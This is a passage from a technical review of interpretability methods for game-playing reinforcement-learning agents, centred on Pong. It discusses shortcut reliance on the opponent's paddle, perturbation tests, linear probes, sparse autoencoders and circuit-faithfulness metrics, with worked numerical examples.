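A third test found little relation between how close an enemy in Amidar was to the player and how bright it was on the saliency map. Enemies had seemed to get brighter as they approached, as one would expect from an agent that watches for nearby danger. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and brightness was weak for all five enemies, and it was positive for some and negative for others. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlation was close to zero. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot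 confirm them.

### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, the clearest hint of a different explanation came from an agent designed to be readable. Delfosse and colleagues built a successive concept bottleneck agent, in which the whole computation must pass through a stage that contains only named quantities. The agent starts from a list of objects with their positions now and one step earlier. From these it computes quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and a decision tree trained to imitate the network then replaces it. Anyone can follow the tree's questions to see why it chose a move.

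These agents played Pong about as well as convolutional ones trained for the same time, with average scores of 17.2 and 16.4 respectively. But in the position that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This rule works because the opponent's paddle stays nearly level with the ball. It may even be safer than following the ball, since the researchers point out that the ball flickers and the opponent's paddle is a steadier guide.

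A cue like this, which goes with the right answer in training but isn't what the task is about, is called a shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues compare it with CoinRun, a platform game whose training levels always had a coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Concept-based and convolutional agents trained on ordinary Pong both fell to about the level of random play when the opponent was invisible but still playing. Yet the convolutional agents' importance maps, made before the change, had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for an agent that plays for good reasons.

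Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new concept-based agents, which scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play when the opponent was invisible. Other agents, given an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, did not learn to depend on the opponent either. Whether training produces the shortcut of relying on the opponent therefore depends on the inputs and the reward.

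### An opponent that stops moving

Hiding a paddle produces a picture that the game never draws. Later experiments kept the opponent visible and changed its behaviour instead. *HackAtari* (2024) is a toolkit of altered Atari games, and in one version of Pong the opponent stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works. The game's code is not public, so the toolkit edits the console's memory while the game runs. When the ball's stored horizontal speed shows that it is heading for the agent, the toolkit keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value.

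The researchers trained agents on ordinary Pong and then tested them in both versions. The table gives the average margin over the middle half of the games, rounded to whole points.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| PPO, input shows only the objects | 18 | 12 |
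| People without special skill | −15 | −12 |
| Random moves | −21 | −21 |

The first four agents estimate the future reward of each action, as the 2013 network of Mnih and colleagues did, while PPO and IMPALA train a policy. Nearly all of the agents that saw the full picture went from winning easily to losing by about 21 points to 6. People did slightly better in the altered game, as one would expect when the opponent has a handicap, but the uncertainty ranges of the two human averages overlap widely. Each game had at least eight human players.

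The drop to −15 rather than −21 is roughly what we would expect if the agent follows the opponent. The opponent's frozen paddle is still level with the ball after a flat shot but not after a steep one, so an agent that copies its height will hit flat shots and miss steep ones. In the example from the previous section, the ball at (100, 60) with velocity (+4, −2) left the opponent's side, at horizontal position 20, twenty steps earlier at height 100. The opponent would still be near 100 when the ball arrived at 40.

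Not every agent collapsed. IMPALA lost only three points, which is within the range of uncertainty, and PPO agents that received pictures showing only the objects fell from 18 to 12. It is unclear whether IMPALA's larger network explains its result, because the PPO agents have the standard network in the paper's main text and an IMPALA-style one in its appendix. A result about one Pong agent may not hold for another.

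### What the collapse does not prove

The convolutional agents fail when the opponent disappears, but this is weak evidence that they follow the rule shown by the tree. Strictly speaking, that rule belongs to the tree, which imitates the network of a different, concept-based agent. That agent received a short list of coordinates that included the opponent's height. A convolutional network has to find the ball and the paddles in the pixels, and the easiest rule to learn from a list may not be the easiest to learn from a picture. Both kinds of agent had the same incentive to use the shortcut, but that doesn't show that both used it.

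The maps are weak evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. If the network used only the opponent's height and its own, changing the ball would not change the logits, so the ball should have been dark in the maps. If the ball did affect the logits, a mixture of rules, like the one with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the previous section, fits the maps better.

Hiding the opponent's paddle in Pong also gives the agent an unfamiliar picture. In Atrey and colleagues' terms, this is a distortion, a change to the pixels that leaves the state of the game unchanged. Convolutional agents can fail badly on unfamiliar pictures for reasons unrelated to strategy. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the agent's own boxer red in Boxing, the PPO agent's score fell from 99 to −1. When they coloured the paddle and ball red in Breakout, its score fell from 391 to 4. The simplest reading is that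 the first layers no longer recognised the objects, not that the Boxing agent's strategy was to follow the colour of its own boxer. A Pong network that had never processed a screen without a left paddle might break down in a similar way even if its policy depended mainly on the ball.

Blüml and colleagues address this worry by testing agents on simplified games. They argue that if an altered game is easier for people and an agent still fails, the agent must have learned the wrong thing. But people have seen objects move all their lives before they play Pong, so a change that is trivial for them may still be very different from anything the network was trained on.

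Freezing the opponent gives better evidence than making it invisible because every object is still on the screen. But in training the opponent moved almost in step with the ball, so a stack of four frames in which the ball climbs while the opponent stands still is unusual too. We can't tell from the final score whether the agent is confidently going to the wrong place or its calculation has broken down.

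### The state that would separate the two readings

The direction of an agent's mistake can show whether it uses the ball or follows the opponent. In the last row of the table in the previous section, the agent's paddle is at 50, the ball is at (100, 60) flying horizontally, and the opponent is at 40. The opponent is visible and drawn as usual, so only the pairing of its height with the ball's is new. An agent that uses the ball should go down, while one that follows the opponent should go up, which the invented version does with probability 0.57. If only the opponent moves, to 60, the opponent-following agent should go down with that same probability, and the ball-using agent should behave as before.

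If the agent is reacting only to the unfamiliarity of the images, its probabilities might shift when the opponent moves, but there is no reason to expect them to favour up whenever the opponent is above the agent's paddle and down whenever the opponent is below it. Testing many opponent heights, with several positions of the ball and the agent's paddle, would make an accidental match with this pattern unlikely.

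The same test can be run over whole games, and *JAXtari* lists a version of Pong in which the opponent moves at random. The share of approaching balls that the agent returns is a better measure there than the score, because a random opponent misses many balls and even a poor agent would win points. For comparison, *JAXtari* can also shift the opponent sideways, which makes the picture unfamiliar but keeps the opponent's height correlated with the ball's. If an agent copes with the sideways shift but fails against the random opponent, novelty alone is unlikely to explain the failure.

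The test would also measure how much an agent relies on the opponent if it mixes several rules. For the invented agents, the logit for down minus the logit for up equals 0.2 · e. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two action probabilities, so anyone can calculate it from them. Raising the opponent's height by 20 changes the difference by 4 if the agent only follows the opponent, by 0.8 if the opponent's height has a weight of 0.2 in a mixture, and by 0 if the agent ignores the opponent. Raising the agent's own paddle by 20 changes it by −4 in every case. The weight on the opponent is the first effect divided by the second, with the sign reversed. A trained network may not combine the heights so simply. In that case the ratio would vary from one state to the next, which would be evidence against all the simple rules.

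## When a network can be said to represent the ball

Moving the opponent's paddle and recording the action probabilities shows whether a Pong agent's choices depend on the paddle, but not what information the network has between the pixels and the logits. An explanation by features requires an activation that carries information such as the ball's height. Researchers use different kinds of evidence to claim that a network "represents" the ball's height, some much weaker than others.

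### Decodable, located, used

A property is decodable from a layer if a simple formula can recover it from the layer's activations on inputs that were not used to fit the formula. The formula has to be simple because the screen determines the ball's height, so a complex enough formula could recover the height from the raw pixels, which do not represent it. Researchers therefore usually allow only a weighted sum of the activations.

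A property is located if someone can point to the unit, channel or direction that carries it and give the scale. The arrival unit in the invented circuit meets both conditions. The activation should also track the property itself, not another quantity that usually correlates with it.

A network uses a property if changing the activation that carries it, and nothing else in the layer, changes the action probabilities as a change in the property would. For example, raising the activation of the invented arrival unit shifts the logits just as a ball arriving lower on the screen would.

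The invented network could have one more unit, whose activation equals the opponent's height and whose weights to all three logits are zero. We could then decode the opponent's height and locate it in that unit, but it would not affect the agent's action. Real networks could well contain such units, since the value head shares the layer.

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations that predicts a labelled property:

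ŷ = w · h + b

The predicted value, such as the ball's height, is ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight per unit, and b is a constant. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, records its activations on thousands of frames, and chooses w and b to minimize the squared error, often with a penalty on large weights. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that.

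The labels come from the console's memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented game code to work out which of the 128 bytes hold the positions and scores in 22 games. Pong has six such variables: the two paddle heights, the ball's two coordinates, and the two scores. They fitted probes on 35,000 frames to networks that encode pictures but don't choose actions, and scored the probes with F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1. On Pong, always guessing the most common value scored 0.10, and probes on an untrained network scored 0.17. Probes on a network trained with their own method scored 0.81, and a network trained directly on the labels scored 0.87.

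Probes of the untrained network scored 0.44 on average across all 22 games, so a probe can do fairly well on a network that has learned nothing. A low score doesn't prove that the information is missing. Norton's agents reached expert play on top of random, untrained convolutional layers, so those layers must have passed on enough information about the ball, whether or not a weighted sum could have read it out.

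In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two networks that predict a game's next frames but do not play it. Linear probes for the ball's position in Pong reached R² values of 0.97 and 0.98. Small neural networks used as probes did only slightly better, at 0.995 and 0.99, so the position is stored in a nearly linear form.

### The ball or the opponent's paddle

Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of 99.6 per cent between the ball's height and the opponent's during random play in ordinary Pong, so a linear prediction of one from the other can reach an R² of about 0.99. If the correlation is similar in Zhang's frames, a probe for ball height could score 0.99, slightly above Zhang's linear probes, on a layer that held the opponent's height and nothing about the ball. Zhang compared the probes with random networks and shuffled labels, but neither control addresses this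 problem, because both would score badly whichever height the trained network held. The problem does not arise for the ball's horizontal position, which has no such stand-in.

Frames in which the two heights vary independently can show whether a probe reads the ball or the opponent. A researcher could draw the heights at random, write them into the console's memory, as HackAtari does to freeze the opponent, and let the game run for a few frames so that the stack shows normal ball movement. A probe fitted on ordinary frames then predicts the ball's height on the new ones. If the ball is at 60 and the opponent at 40, a probe that reads the ball returns about 60, and one that reads the opponent returns about 40. A probe may also return 50, because if two directions carry nearly the same number on the ordinary frames, a penalty on large weights favours giving each a weight of 0.5 (0.5² + 0.5²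 is less than 1²).

A second probe, fitted on the decorrelated frames, shows whether the layer holds the ball's height at all. In these frames, the agent's own paddle should also vary independently of the ball, since a good agent keeps the two close together. Many of the shots should be steep, so that the height at which the ball arrives differs from its present height. If the first probe fails on the new frames, the unfamiliar pictures may be the cause, and shifting the opponent sideways is again a useful way to check this.

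### From decoding to use

A probe that passes all these tests shows only that the layer contains the information. Fitting the probe doesn't involve the weights that lead from the layer to the logits, so the result would be the same if those weights were zero. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of an agent for a box-pushing puzzle, makes this point. The researchers also edited the activations to change the probe's output and counted how often the agent's action changed to match.

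Zhang also tried an intervention, on the network that predicts Breakout frames. It added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations:

h′ = h + α · ŵ

where ŵ is the probe's weights scaled to length 1. The larger α was, the more the network's predictions changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. But pushing a network's activations in almost any direction changes its output more the harder one pushes, and Zhang reports no comparison with a random direction. It would be more convincing if a push along the ball direction made the predicted ball move.

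Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses tasks small enough that the right answer is known at every step. The agent chooses some of the symbols in a sequence, the rest are random, and the reward depends on a hidden state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is even. Allchin pushes the activations along the probe's direction, checks whether the action changes as the task's rules predict, and compares the result with that of a random direction of the same length.

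Allchin's agents also usually had a decodable state when they earned a high reward. In one task, the state was a remainder after division by 3. An agent trained with a weak algorithm got 51 per cent of the best possible reward, close to the 48 per cent for random play, and its probe beat guessing by only 0.02. With five times as much training, the agent got 95 per cent and the probe beat guessing by 0.34. In rare cases, however, agents earned a high reward without a decodable state, so good play does not prove that a network represents the state, even in the weakest sense.

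### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found, named and then removed features in an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of every level. They calculated how much each activation in the third of five convolutional layers contributed to the agent's value estimate. They compressed these contributions into a few directions and named each direction by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most. The names included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

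To blind the agent to a feature with direction v, they edited the next layer's weights so that it received

h′ = h − (v · h / ‖v‖²) v

which is the original activation without its component along v. They tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to enemies stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the agent used the feature, and used it for buzzsaws. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them. The edited agent was only partly blind, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

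The coin feature did less well in later tests. Other researchers put the published agent in levels with the coin in a random place, and it ran past the coin to the end of the level, like the CoinRun agents in the previous section. The coin generally did not raise the value estimate in these levels, although it had in the original analysis, and no single feature responded to coins regardless of their surroundings. Some of this may be because the altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game. Even so, a feature that the value head uses can be very weak evidence of what the policy is aiming at.

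Hilton and colleagues also found that more of an agent's features were interpretable if it had trained on many different levels. Two researchers judged 4 to 53 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 70 to 96 per cent in agents trained on 100,000, depending on the agent and the rater. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training produces interpretable features, but call this hypothesis highly unproven. It isn't clear what the hypothesis predicts for Pong, which has only one court but many possible positions for the ball and paddles.

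### Moving the cheese inside a maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They then overwrote these channels with their activations from a different maze and looked at the square where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11 per cent. The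 channels therefore affect the agent mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

Setting the activation at a single position in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The researchers measured this effect by averaging the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. The score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways to track it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) later analysed a maze network too, and reported features for walls and paths and the same pull towards the top right corner.

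In Pong, the corresponding experiment would be to find a channel that is active at the ball's position, move that activation to another height, and see whether the paddle follows. The edit would also have to account for the ball's direction, which a position-only channel does not encode.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In the maze study, people found the features by looking through 128 channels, and a feature spread over many channels would have been easy to miss. A sparse autoencoder automates the search. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a few active parts at a time. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, give the steps for a common type:

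1. The encoder gives every candidate feature a score, s = W_enc · h + b_enc, where h is the layer's list of activations.
2. A cutoff keeps only the highest scores, for example the top 50, and sets the rest to zero. The result z is the sparse code.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer, and z says how much of each direction to add.
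4. Training adjusts all the weights to make the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² small on average over many recorded activations.

An older version replaces the cutoff with a penalty on the total size of z, which also pushes most entries to zero.

For example, suppose a layer has two units and its autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with no constants, and the cutoff keeps only the highest score. For the activations (3, 4), the scores are 3, 4 and 5, so the code keeps the third feature at 5, and the decoder returns 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The third feature alone reconstructs activations that would otherwise take the first two. For (3, 3), the scores are 3, 3 and 4.2, and the decoder returns (2.52, 3.36). The difference, (0.48, −0.36), is the remainder, which the code does not describe.

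After a sparse autoencoder is trained, a person names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Sparse autoencoders suit properties that are usually absent, such as a nearby enemy. The ball's height in Pong is a number that matters in nearly every frame, so a sparse autoencoder might well split it into many features, such as "ball near the top and rising", with no single feature for the height itself.

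### Ms. Pac-Man and a game of hidden rules

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie trained a sparse autoencoder on a deep Q-network that plays Ms. Pac-Man by estimating the future reward of each action. The autoencoder had 2,048 features for a layer of 512 units, with 50 active at a time. About 80 per cent of the features never activated in 1,000 games. Feature 55 was active in about 1 per cent of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It raised the estimates for going up or continuing left and lowered the estimate for turning back.

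Feature 1410 was active only when the player was losing its last life. It pushed the estimates towards up and right, although the game ignores the joystick by then. This feature affects the network's outputs but cannot affect the game, so a claim that a network uses a feature should say whether it means an effect on the outputs or on the game. DuPlessie worked out the effects on the outputs from the output weights, without changing any features during play.

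In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie trained 24 such networks, whose average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411, and an autoencoder for each. Between 70 and 85 per cent of the features were dead. The best networks tended to have a moderate number of live features, but a curve fitted to the 24 results explained only a third of the variation in score. DuPlessie also showed how removing single features changed the estimated rewards, but again not how this changed play.

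Tan, Zhao and colleagues studied an agent for a game in which each board has nine objects and the agent must put each one in the right bucket. One of two hidden rules decides which bucket goes with which shape, and the agent only finds out whether each move was accepted. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the loss has three parts:

loss = ‖ĥ − h‖² + β · ‖z‖₁ + α · ‖G(z) − ℓ‖²

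The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total size of the code. In the third, G is a linear layer that predicts the agent's action logits ℓ from the code, and α was 0.1.

The researchers labelled each decision with the shape and bucket the agent chose and looked for features that were active on decisions with one label. They selected a feature if at least 80 per cent of the decisions on which it was active had the label. For the four shapes, at least one of the features selected for a shape was active on 78.5 per cent of the decisions with that shape. For the four buckets, the figure was 100 per cent. But when at least one of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent had chosen that bucket only 51 per cent of the time, because the features' errors add up.

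One feature was active at the start of games, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, a move that is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The move succeeded about half the time, as one would expect if the agent were testing a guess. This evidence is only suggestive, because Tan and colleagues labelled the features but never changed them. The third part of the loss trains the code to predict the agent's choices, so features that match chosen buckets are partly a product of the method. Their overall scores cover shapes and buckets, but not the rule the agent has to infer.

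### Changing features while a robot works

Jin and colleagues did change features during play, in two policies that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. They divided recordings of the arm's movement into events such as grasping and releasing, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those events. Then they set one top-ranked feature to zero for a whole attempt at a task, and repeated this for the next. They added only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the real activations,

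h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where Dec is the decoder, z is the original code and z′ is the edited one. This leaves the remainder in place. The table gives the average share of tasks the robot completed.

| Part of the policy | No edit | Top-ranked feature set to zero | Random feature set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision and language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
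| π0.5, action part, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the ranking clearly found features that matter. But setting the features ranked for one task to zero in a different task lowered success by about as much (17.3 points, compared with 17.8 in the original task), so the features probably belong to movements that many tasks share. A milder test in the action part of π0.5 reduced a feature at layer 17 to 60 per cent of its strength, and success fell from 99 to 77 per cent. A change of the same size in a random direction lowered success to 89 per cent, so part of the drop comes from disturbing the layer at all.

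Some edits changed how the robot moved without making it fail the task. Making one feature 1.5 times as strong caused the arm to lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher on average, and all 20 attempts succeeded. A change like this is better evidence of a feature's role than a drop in the success rate, because it shows which aspect of the movement changed.

### The remainder can carry the behaviour

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activations exactly, and the part it misses may matter more than its size suggests. Jin and colleagues tested this by running robots on the reconstructions instead of the real activations. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the robot completed none of its tasks. At layer 31, it completed 34.8 per cent, about half its normal rate. The researchers explain that OpenVLA chooses each movement from a fixed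 set of steps, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and errors build up as the robot moves. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, kept at least 95 per cent of its tasks at every layer tested.

A Pong agent also chooses between discrete actions. An account built on features that explain 99.9 per cent of the variance in its 512-unit layer could still fail to predict its moves. The check used on OpenVLA is easy to run on a Pong agent, and if the features failed it, they could not fully explain the agent's moves on their own.

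### Another autoencoder, other features

Jin and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting points. Between any two autoencoders, zero to two of the five top-ranked features matched. But in the action part of π0.5, setting the top features to zero lowered success by 67 to 89 points with all three autoencoders. An explanation of an agent that names "feature 63" therefore depends partly on which autoencoder was used.

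The cutoff also affects the result. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) studies language models with autoencoders on two neighbouring layers. With publicly available autoencoders, setting one feature in the earlier layer to zero changed which features made the cutoff in the later layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in the later layer's code. A feature may therefore seem to switch off only because another has narrowly overtaken it in the ranking, while the layer has barely changed.

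Finally, an autoencoder's features depend on the activations it was trained on. In the two-unit example, suppose the first unit follows the ball's height and the second follows the opponent's. In ordinary Pong the two rise and fall together, so a sparse autoencoder would use one feature for both to keep fewer features active, and someone would probably call it "ball". Training on the decorrelated frames described above would remove the reason to merge them. A larger autoencoder may not help. DuPlessie found that feature 63 was active in two unrelated situations, although the same autoencoder had well over a thousand unused features.

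### Names that people already have

People name features using the concepts they use for the game. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines agents that have to choose between an object with the colour of their training goal and one with its shape. Some agents seemed to prefer shape, which the paper traces to the colour channel (red, green or blue) through which an agent happened to detect its goal. "Prefers shape" described the choices well enough but misdescribed what the network had learned.

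A Pong feature that someone calls "ball near the top" could likewise be a detector for a few bright pixels in certain places. Both descriptions fit every normal frame, but they differ if the ball changes colour. The performance of Blüml and colleagues' Breakout agent collapsed after such a change, which suggests that the pixel description may often be the better one.

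## Finding the parts that matter, and why that is not yet an explanation

Even a well-named feature is only one piece of a circuit. To find the others, researchers usually remove or replace parts of the network and measure how much the output changes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, define the effect of an internal quantity z on an output measure m as

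effect = m(x) − m(x, with z set to z′)

where x is the input and z′ is the replacement value. For the invented Pong agent, let m be the logit for down minus the logit for up. With the paddle at 50 and the ball due to arrive at 40, m is −2. If someone sets the arrival unit to 60, m becomes +2, so the effect is −4.

A large effect shows that this unit matters for this input. Other units may matter too, and this one may do nothing in other states, so researchers also score whole circuits over many inputs.

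### Four ways to score a circuit

Let F be a measure of performance, such as the average margin in Pong. F(M) is the result of the whole network M, and F(C) is the result when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C. F(M∖C) is the result when they ablate the circuit and leave the rest, and F(∅) is the result when they ablate everything. Then

sufficiency = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

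necessity = [F(M) − F(M∖C)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

An ideal circuit scores 1 on both. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the sufficiency score "faithfulness" and 1 minus the necessity score "completeness". On a grammar test where a language model has to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are", about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both. The name "faithfulness" can mislead, because a circuit can reproduce a network's results even when nobody knows what its parts compute.

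Both scores can also mislead when a network has backup parts. Suppose a Pong network has two arrival units, and the second takes over if the first stops activating. Either unit is sufficient, but removing just one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found similar backups in GPT-2 small, a language model. They gave it sentences in which John gives something to someone and the model has to supply the name "Mary". When they removed all the parts that seemed to copy the name to the output, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other parts took over.

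They therefore added two criteria, in which K is any set of parts of the circuit:

completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K

minimality: for every part v of C, |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large for at least one K that leaves v out

A circuit is complete if it keeps matching the network when the same parts are removed from both. A circuit with only the first arrival unit is incomplete, because without that unit the circuit does nothing while the network still plays. A circuit is minimal if every part makes a difference in some situation. The second arrival unit meets this condition because removing it matters once the first is gone.

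There are far too many sets K to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled some at random, and on these their circuit looked complete. They then searched for the sets where the circuit and the model differed most, and found some where the gap was 87 per cent of the model's original score. They also tried a smaller circuit that left out the spare parts they had discovered. It was easier to prove incomplete, but with nothing else removed, its score was closer to the model's, 0.1 away compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit.

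In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned criteria like these into statistical tests. In the equivalence test, for example, the circuit and the network should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three of the strictest tests. Four circuits that researchers had found in trained networks all failed the equivalence test, although they matched their networks better than random sets of connections did. Removing about half the connections from one of these four did not make it match its network any less well.

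### What takes the place of a removed part

A unit always passes on some number, so "removing" it means choosing a replacement. For the invented agent's arrival unit, the choice decides what we see:

- If the unit is set to zero, the agent behaves as if every ball will arrive above the upper wall. The paddle goes to the top of the court and stays there.
- If the unit is set to its average, which is about 96 when balls arrive evenly between the walls at 16 and 176, the paddle waits in the middle and returns the balls that happen to come there.
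- If the unit takes its value from another game, the paddle goes where some other ball would have arrived.

The same unit is therefore necessary to a different degree in each case, because the paddle in the middle would lose by less than the one at the top.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing a value with an average or with a value from another input deletes only the information that varies between inputs, while replacing it with zero also deletes whatever is constant. One of their examples is a small hand-built network in which one connection carries only the position of each symbol in a sequence, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero ruins the result, so it belongs to the circuit by that test, but not by the test of replacing its value with one from another input, which changes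 nothing. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task that the circuit has to perform.

They also retested the circuit of Wang and colleagues, which had recovered 87 per cent of the model's score. Other reasonable ways of running the test gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0. A circuit can score above 100 per cent if it leaves out parts that work against the right answer, and GPT-2 small has such parts. Wang and colleagues' circuit also matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A Pong circuit could likewise reach the right average margin while choosing different moves from the agent.

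Different replacements sometimes give the same result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies language models that learn from a few examples to give sums that are one too high. When the researchers removed a set of components, the models went back to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to the input. This agreement makes it unlikely that the result depends on the choice of replacement.

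Test results also depend on whether researchers keep whole units or single connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared the two on circuits that copy symbols in language models. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of the selected units than when they kept only the connections the search had selected. Keeping every connection let through a lot of computation that wasn't part of the circuit.

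### Searching for circuits automatically

Testing parts by hand is slow, so several programs automate it. One of them, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards through the network. It replaces the value on one connection with the value from another input and discards the connection if the output barely changes. This test is exact but takes a lot of computation, because each connection would need its own runs of the network, and the fully connected layer of the standard Pong network alone has about 1.6 million incoming connections.

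Attribution methods are faster because they estimate all the effects from the network's gradients:

estimated effect = (change in the unit) · (rate at which the output changes with the unit)

The estimate can be badly wrong when the network's output bends sharply. For example, the invented network computes the ball's straight-line arrival height u and then corrects it for a bounce off the wall at 176. At u = 170 there is no bounce, so the final height rises by 1 for every 1 that u rises. For a change from 170 to 274, the estimate is therefore a rise of 104, but the final height actually falls from 170 to 78, a change of −92. Integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues also tested, averages the rate over the whole path between the two values. The final height rises by 6 over the first 6 units and falls by 98 over the remaining 98, so this method gives the correct change of −92.

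A third kind of program learns which connections to keep. *Edge pruning*, as described in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gives every connection an adjustable switch and trains the switches to make this sum small:

difference from the full network's output + λ · (number of connections kept)

The constant λ sets how strongly the program prefers small circuits.

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) applies learned switches to DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a model of its environment and carries information from one step to the next in memory. The paper reports that subnetworks with as little as 0.16 per cent of the weights kept the agent's full performance on tasks that need memory. Editing the agent through these subnetworks changed its behaviour as intended 90 per cent of the time on average. This is strong evidence that a small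 part of the network can control what the agent does.

It is weaker evidence that the full agent uses only that part. The same study found that applying the switches to an agent from an earlier stage of training made it play better. Choosing which weights to keep can therefore add ability, much as training does, so a subnetwork may perform well partly because the search improved it. Norton cites work that found capable subnetworks even inside untrained random networks. Also, 0.16 per cent of a network with 10 million weights is still 16,000 weights, and someone would have to work out what they compute.

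### Pong with a handful of neurons

Norton's Pong agents have two trained layers of 64 neurons on top of frozen random image layers. They use so few neurons that no search is needed to find the ones that matter. Norton counts a neuron in the first trained layer as active if its average activation exceeds 0.01.

The paper's summary gives 1 to 3 active neurons for Pong without sticky actions, but its results for individual agents are different:

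| Image layers and training | Active neurons in each agent | Average margin of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no sticky actions | 3, 4, 6, 8, 8 | 18.8, 16.3, 19.5, 19.8, 20.1 |
| Frozen, sticky actions phased in | 5, 7, 11 | 14.1, 18.4, 18.7 |
| Frozen, sticky actions throughout | 3 | 15.2 |
| Frozen, sticky actions throughout, second training program | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | −0.9, −11.5, −11.2, −3.8, −5.2 |
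| Trained, sticky actions phased in | 64, 64, 64 | 14.4, 20.6, 20.5 |

The agents with one or two active neurons all lose on average. Strong play takes at least three, and usually more. An agent that wins by about 19 points with three active neurons still has unusually few neurons to explain.

To test sufficiency, Norton set all the inactive neurons to zero. The three-neuron agent trained with sticky actions went from +15.2 to +14.8, a sufficiency of 0.99 if we take −21 as the result with everything removed. One of the one-neuron agents went from −11.2 to −11.6, a sufficiency of 0.96, so its circuit gets a nearly perfect sufficiency score even though the agent it reproduces plays badly.

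### The neuron labelled "value encoder"

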